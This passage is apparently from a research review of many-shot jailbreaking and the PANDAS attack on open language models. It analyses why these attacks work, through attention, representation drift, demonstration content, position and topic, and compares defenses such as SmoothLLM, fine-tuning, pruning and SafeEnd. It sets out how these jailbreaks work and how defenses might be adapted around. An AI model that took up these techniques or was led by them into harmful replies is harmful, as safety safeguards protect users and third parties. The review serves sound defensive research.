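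Even if PA and ND make a model draw more on earlier replies, the model may be copying something other than the compliance in them. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in which every answer began with the same neutral label. Llama-3.1-8B used the label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had picked up the format of the earlier answers but still refused. Gemma-4-31B, a larger open model from Google, almost never copied the format when it refused, so the link between copying and complying differs between models.

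### Attention to the harmful request

Since the shares add up to 1, a higher R at the target prompt also means less attention on the request. The model might then comply because the harmful words carry less weight, not because the demonstrations carry more. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) propose this explanation for jailbreaks in general in *Attention Slipping*. They looked only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates the first token of its reply. They measured the attention from this token to the harmful request, then divided it by the amount without any surrounding jailbreak text.

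Any added text is likely to lower this ratio, so they needed a comparison at equal length. For 100 AdvBench requests, they built prompts with MSJ and two other attacks, then replaced varying amounts of the surrounding text, from none to all, with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attacks succeeded and the lower the ratio fell, on all four open models they tested. This control is imperfect because a repeated placeholder may attract less attention than ordinary text on any subject, but PANDAS has no comparable control.

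Hu and colleagues also changed attention directly by dividing the term q·k/√d by a number below 1, which makes the large attention weights larger and the small ones smaller. They applied this to previously successful prompts from four kinds of attack. The success rate fell from 100% to 47% on Llama-3.1-8B and to 51% on average across the four models, while quality on ordinary requests fell slightly.

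Attention therefore affects whether these attacks work, but the experiment doesn't establish how. Hu and colleagues describe two possibilities. Sharper attention may focus on the harmful request, which triggers a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so the model loses track of the request and never answers it. Only the first would support their explanation, but either could lower the success rate.

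### Drift in the model's representation

Attention weights show where a model takes information from, but not how that information affects the model. Chen and colleagues found evidence of the effect, which is that a harmful question's representation drifts towards harmless prompts. They argue that this drift is more than distracted attention, and in their fine-tuning account the attention weights help set the size of each training-like step.

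If PA raises attention to the demonstrations, each one might move the representation further, and the attack would need fewer of them. That would connect the two analyses, but Chen and colleagues measured drift only for ordinary harmful demonstrations, so the connection is untested. They also plotted the representations on two axes fitted to separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which would miss movement in other directions.

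Drift alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. The representations reached the harmless side by 16 shots in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, yet in the same study plain MSJ succeeded on only 22% of requests against Qwen at 32 shots. Ma and colleagues saw Qwen give harmless, loosely related replies, which may explain part of this difference, since a model that treated the request as harmless might well answer that way.

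### Whether the content of the demonstrations matters

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the explanations of MSJ so far, that harmful demonstrations matter because they are harmful. They filled context windows of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary essays or meaningless Latin-like text, and concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content or the number of shots. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 0% with eight harmful demonstrations, 22% with eight harmless ones and 40% with eight made of meaningless text.

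Dai and Patel found the opposite on the same model. With 64 demonstrations, of which a quarter were harmful, Llama complied with harmful requests 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations at all. With half of them harmful it complied 7 points more often, and with three quarters, 17 points more. They also kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted

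log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ ln(Nₕ + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1),

where Nₕ is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. For Llama, β₂ was −0.178. Adding 31 harmless demonstrations would then lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 35%. The harmless ones came first in these prompts, so they did not separate the harmful ones from the final request. The overall pattern held when Dai and Patel used harmless rewrites of the harmful questions, which makes differences in style or length an unlikely cause.

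The effect depends on the model. Harmless demonstrations also reduced compliance in Gemma-4-31B, had no significant effect in OLMo-3.1-32B, and slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that resisted the attack throughout. But the two studies disagree about Llama-3.1-8B, and their designs differ in several ways.

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
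| Opening of the prompt | In most tests, an instruction to play an unrestricted AI | No such instruction described |
| Form of the demonstrations | Text with speaker labels | Earlier turns in a chat |
| Largest context | About 128,000 tokens | 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters |
| Mixes compared | All harmful, all harmless, half and half | Five shares from 0% to 100% harmful |
| Harmful requests | 50, chosen because models refused them | 1,404, of which Llama answered 33.8% without demonstrations |
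| Measure | Harmful reply, judged by GPT-4o | Absence of refusal, judged by a classifier |

The opening instruction may be the most important difference. It is itself a jailbreak attempt, and following it with many harmful answers may make the attack easier for a safety-trained model to recognise. This is consistent with one of Kim and colleagues' tests, in which harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but worse afterwards. Without the instruction, the pressure to comply comes mainly from the demonstrations, and harmless ones may add none. This is only a plausible reading, because Kim and colleagues compared different instructions using only harmful demonstrations.

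Their evidence for length over content is also weaker than their conclusion. With harmful demonstrations, their attack never succeeded on more than 10% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B in the main 512-example test, whereas Ma and colleagues reached about 75% on AdvBench with 32 shots. On this model, they were therefore comparing attacks that mostly failed. Length clearly matters, but where long prompts succeeded, content also made a large difference. At 512 examples, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 86.6% of requests after harmful demonstrations, 70.8% after harmless ones and 10% after meaningless ones. Llama-3.1-70B did so for 84.8% after harmful demonstrations and 33.1% after harmless ones, although with eight examples the order reversed, to 4% and 89.5%.

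### Position and topic

Dai and Patel also found that later demonstrations have more influence. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied about 19 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The gap was 35 points on Gemma and 13 on OLMo. This is compatible with the shuffling test on MSJ prompts, where every demonstration was harmful, so reordering them changed little about the content near the target.

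R adds up the attention to all earlier segments, so a target prompt that attends mainly to the last demonstration can have the same R as one that attends evenly to all 32. The separate values of S(i,j) would distinguish the two cases and show whether praise strengthens the influence of the whole dialogue or only of the latest exchange, but Ma and colleagues report only R.

The attention analysis doesn't cover AS, so evidence for how it works has to come from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues tested six sets of demonstrations that each covered one harmful topic. No topic was consistently better than the others, and mixing topics did not consistently help. If that held generally, searching over topics would help little. But Kim and colleagues took their demonstrations from public datasets, and they suggest that demonstrations may work better when their content is new to the model. Ma and colleagues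 generated new demonstrations, so topics may matter more in their attack.

Newer models do respond to variety, at least in short prompts. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text, using at most 12 demonstrations. Their account, like the Bayesian account of MSJ, treats each harmful demonstration as evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour. Harmless demonstrations count against that mode, and harmful ones on the same topic provide partly overlapping evidence. In text attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, eight harmful demonstrations succeeded 26.15% of the time when all covered one topic and 41.92% when each covered a different one. When only two of the eight were harmful, the success rate was 12.17%, close to the 10.81% with none, which agrees with Dai and Patel's finding on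 Llama.

On this account, AS makes the average demonstration stronger by drawing more often on the most persuasive topics, but it also makes the demonstrations more repetitive. The mixes that the search found for Llama favour a few topics and keep several others, which is what this trade-off would produce. It is uncertain whether the trade-off still applies at 64 shots or more, since repetition may matter less, or more, once every topic already appears several times.

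## Which defenses were tested and how they did

The PANDAS success rates given so far are for models protected only by their own safety training. Ma and colleagues also tested PANDAS on Llama-3.1-8B with several added defenses, and none came close to stopping the attack. Later defenses did much better, especially one that adds a single refusal after the user's request, but most of the evidence for them comes from attacks that weren't designed to get around them.

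### Defenses in the PANDAS paper

Ma and colleagues ran these tests on the 50 prompts of AdvBench50. The defenses all date from 2023, before many-shot jailbreaking became public.

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that look too improbable to a language model. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Some other jailbreaks add strings of near-random characters, which score high. PANDAS consists of ordinary sentences, and the filter had no effect on it.

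Self-Reminder starts the input with a reminder to follow safety rules. In-context defense starts the prompt with a harmful question and a refusal. Retokenization breaks words into unusual pieces by inserting spaces at random. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. Ma and colleagues used five copies.

The table gives ASR-L in percent at 64, 128 and 256 shots.

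| Defense | PANDAS, 64 | PANDAS, 128 | PANDAS, 256 | MSJ, 64 | MSJ, 128 | MSJ, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98 | 94 | 82 | 84 | 80 |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 98 | 94 | 82 | 84 | 80 |
| Self-Reminder | 96 | 94 | 94 | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| Retokenization | 90 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |
| SmoothLLM | 76 | 82 | 86 | 66 | 74 | 78 |
| In-context defense, original example | 92 | 96 | 96 | 70 | 74 | 76 |
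| In-context defense, example in the attack's format | 98 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Self-Reminder and in-context defense (original) | 90 | 96 | 96 | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM | 80 | 92 | 92 | 60 | 62 | 80 |

Each prompt counts for two points, so most of the differences for PANDAS are only one or two prompts and mean little. SmoothLLM had the clearest effect, cutting successes at 64 shots from 48 prompts to 38.

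The attacker also gets three attempts at each prompt, and a defense has to block all of them. If all prompts were equally hard, attack success rates of 96% and 76% would correspond to about 66% and 38% per attempt. SmoothLLM may therefore block more individual attempts than the table suggests, but an attacker who keeps trying would still usually succeed.

Ma and colleagues write that combining Self-Reminder with SmoothLLM gave the largest reductions in attack success at 64 shots, 22 points for MSJ and 26 for PANDAS. The MSJ figure matches their results table, but for PANDAS the table shows a fall of only 16 points, from 96% to 80%, and SmoothLLM alone did slightly better.

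### Why added noise stops working

Retokenization and SmoothLLM both add noise to the prompt, which can break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters. A many-shot prompt doesn't depend on one, and it repeats its pattern so often that the noise becomes part of the pattern. In replies to long prompts, Ma and colleagues found harmful answers that imitated the noise, with stray spaces under retokenization and altered characters under SmoothLLM.

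At 256 shots, retokenization raised MSJ's success rate from 80% to 98%, or nine more prompts out of 50. In earlier work by Anil and colleagues, swapping, translating or replacing the speaker labels in an MSJ dialogue seemed to make the attack more effective. They suggested that the altered prompts were unlike the text used in safety training. The same could be true of prompts full of the stray spaces that retokenization adds, which may explain the increase.

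SmoothLLM's majority vote can also raise an attack's success rate if the attack is more likely to succeed than fail on each copy of the prompt. With five copies and independent outcomes, an attack that succeeds on each copy with a probability of 30% wins the majority only 16% of the time, but one with a probability of 70% wins it 84% of the time.

### A refusal example that may help the attacker

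Ma and colleagues tested two versions of in-context defense. The original version uses an example of an instruction followed by a refusal that explains the danger. The other follows the attack's format, pairing a question from their own demonstrations with a short refusal like those in the negative demonstrations. Against many-shot jailbreaking at 64 shots, the original version lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 70%, while the other raised it to 88%.

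Their explanation is that the second example acts as another negative demonstration. It lacks the user's correction, but the long run of compliant answers after it may have a similar effect.

The rise from 82% to 88% is only three prompts, and ND alone hardly affected results on the full AdvBench set, so the evidence that the example helps the attacker is weak. The 18-point gap between the two versions is better evidence that the form of a refusal matters. Neither version made much difference against PANDAS.

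### Anthropic's early defenses

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal examples at the start of the prompt had little effect, lowering the success rate of a 205-shot attack with requests about deception from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. In Anthropic's plain-language account, Anil and colleagues say their more successful methods classify and modify prompts before the model receives them. They had not yet measured how much the warnings impair ordinary use.

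These warnings resemble Self-Reminder, which barely affected PANDAS. The models and attacks differed, and so did the placement of the warnings. Self-Reminder's instruction comes before all the demonstrations, whereas Anil and colleagues also put a warning after the request.

Training helped less. Anil and colleagues used supervised examples and reinforcement learning to train models to give harmless replies to MSJ prompts of up to ten shots. Like general safety training, this raised C in the power law C·n^(−α) + K but left α almost unchanged. Training "merely delayed the jailbreak", according to the plain-language account. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, a defense that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many shots, such as 256 instead of 64, to get the same probability of a harmful reply.

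Combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can lower the curve again and undo part of this gain. PANDAS may do the same, since it raises the attack's success rate at a fixed number of shots.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got better results from training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations, number sequences and MSJ prompts of 8 to 65 shots that end in a suitable reply. They also tested input sanitization, in which the operator removes the special markers that separate the speakers in a chat. Attackers then have to invent their own markers, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented ones.

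The table shows the percentage of replies to the longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. These attacks had 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. In the last set, the demonstrations teach the model to insult the user.

| Test set | Original model | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
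| Harmful requests 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Sanitization alone worked very well against harmful requests, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this was only because the small model could not interpret the invented markers. A stronger model might follow them, as Claude did when Anil and colleagues changed its speaker labels.

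Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the curve, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to do. On three of the four test sets, extra shots no longer made the bad reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the invented markers in their training data. Attack length may also explain it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested on attacks no longer than those in their training data.

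Longer attacks could therefore still work. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope remained unfavourable, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000, and Ma and colleagues attacked it with 256 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only plain MSJ, so how well their fine-tuning defends against PANDAS is unknown.

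The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous than the original did, and it learned a new task from examples in the prompt equally well. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in long ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time.

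### Removing weights

Orgad and colleagues changed the model by deleting weights instead of training it further. They gave each weight w a score,

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w, where L = −log P(harmful reply | request).

Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −I(w), so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model produce harmful replies. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

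They then ran 256-shot attacks and scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.425 | 0.239 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.286 | 0.021 | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.240 | 0.013 | 94.7% |

Pruning nearly eliminated useful harmful answers from the two Qwen models under the many-shot attack, but it left the attack with more than half of its original score on Llama. Pruning reduced the scores of three other attacks on Llama by 88% to 99%.

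One possible reason is that the demonstrations partly restore what pruning removed. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples brought back much of its ability to give harmful answers. If many-shot jailbreaking works like temporary fine-tuning, a long prompt could have a similar effect. The Qwen results don't obviously fit this explanation, but Orgad and colleagues advise against reading much into differences between models because they did not optimize the pruning settings for each.

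The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. They also refused too often, including on harmless questions about personal finance. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study how models produce harmful text and say it is not ready to be used as a defense.

### SafeEnd

PANDAS succeeds least often against SafeEnd, a defense that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. It adds one fixed example, a harmful question with a brief refusal, after the user's request. The operator doesn't need to retrain the model or have access to its weights.

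Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with five other defenses. Two, MTSA and MUSE, fine-tune the model to resist attacks over several turns. Goal prioritization generates five candidate replies and ranks them. The table shows the success rate of PANDAS in percent at 32 shots, as judged by Llama-Guard-3.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench |
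|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 96.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 60.0 | 86.0 | 38.5 | 45.0 |
| In-context defense | 58.5 | 84.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Goal prioritization | 55.0 | 80.0 | 34.5 | 40.0 |
| MTSA | 30.5 | 41.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| MUSE | 27.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| SafeEnd | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

SafeEnd reduced PANDAS's success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro from less than 11% to between 4.3% and 4.7%. When Chen and colleagues extended plain MSJ to 256 shots, its success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen.

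Ma and colleagues found that the perplexity filter had no effect on MSJ or PANDAS, but here it lowered PANDAS's success rate by 5 to 10 points. A stricter threshold here could explain the difference, since it would reject more prompts, including some ordinary ones. Consistent with this, the filter slightly lowered Llama's scores on harmless tasks, for example from 78.1 to 77.5 on school mathematics. In both studies, most attacks that worked without the filter still worked with it.

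### Why the position of the refusal matters

SafeEnd depends heavily on where the example goes. Chen and colleagues tried three positions on Llama, using plain MSJ at 32 shots.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

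This helps explain why in-context defense, which puts its refusals at the start, did poorly. It also fits Dai and Patel's finding that later demonstrations influence the model more.

Ma and colleagues blamed the format of their refusal example for its failure to help, but position may matter more. SafeEnd's harmful question opens in the same way as the questions in the attack, yet the example lowered MSJ's success slightly even at the start of the prompt and almost stopped the attack when placed at the end.

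Chen and colleagues say that harmful demonstrations make the request's representation drift away from those of harmful prompts, and that SafeEnd moves it back. This can't be literally right for models like Llama, in which tokens can't attend to later ones, so text added after the request can't change the request's representation. It can change only later representations, including the one from which the model starts its reply. A recent refusal may simply be a strong cue to refuse again.

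### Effects on ordinary use

Chen and colleagues found little sign that SafeEnd makes models refuse harmless requests, which would be expected if a recent refusal were only a general cue to refuse. They tested this on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that test for excessive caution. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Model and test | No defense | SafeEnd | MUSE |
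|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen, XSTest | 19.3 | 19.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen, OKTest | 1.6 | 3.2 | 11.6 |

SafeEnd lowered Llama's average score on seven tests of general and long-context ability from 33.9 to 33.6. MUSE lowered it to 32.1 and MTSA to 31.3. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query, while goal prioritization added 7.5 seconds.

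Llama therefore still answers ordinary questions when an unrelated refusal comes between the question and its reply. This suggests that SafeEnd does not work merely by making the model lose track of the request.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Llama gave harmful answers to 20.75% of HarmBench prompts with no demonstrations. In the SafeEnd tests, it did so for only 4.5% under attack. This is puzzling because SafeEnd would have to do more than cancel the effect of the demonstrations, while barely increasing refusals elsewhere. The two teams may have used different selections of HarmBench prompts, and allowing three attempts per prompt raises the rate that Ma and colleagues report. This discrepancy alone would make an independent test of SafeEnd useful.

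### Attacks adapted to the defense

A defense can look strong because the attacker has not yet tried to get around it. This concern applies mainly to SafeEnd, and matters less for the defenses in the PANDAS paper, which mostly failed even though Ma and colleagues had not adapted the attack to them. Chen and colleagues leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. SafeEnd uses the same published example for every request, so an attacker could test prompts against the exact defense.

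Even the test of SafeEnd against PANDAS may have been incomplete, because Chen and colleagues leave negative demonstrations out of their description of PANDAS. Of the three changes PANDAS makes, this is the most relevant to a defense built on a refusal. Negative demonstrations added little to attacks on the undefended Llama, but that doesn't show how well they would work against SafeEnd.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested one adaptive attack, in which the attacker responds to sanitization by inventing new speaker markers. The fine-tuned model still replied appropriately at least 97% of the time. However, they generated the test markers in the same way as the training markers, so an attacker who used a very different format might do better.
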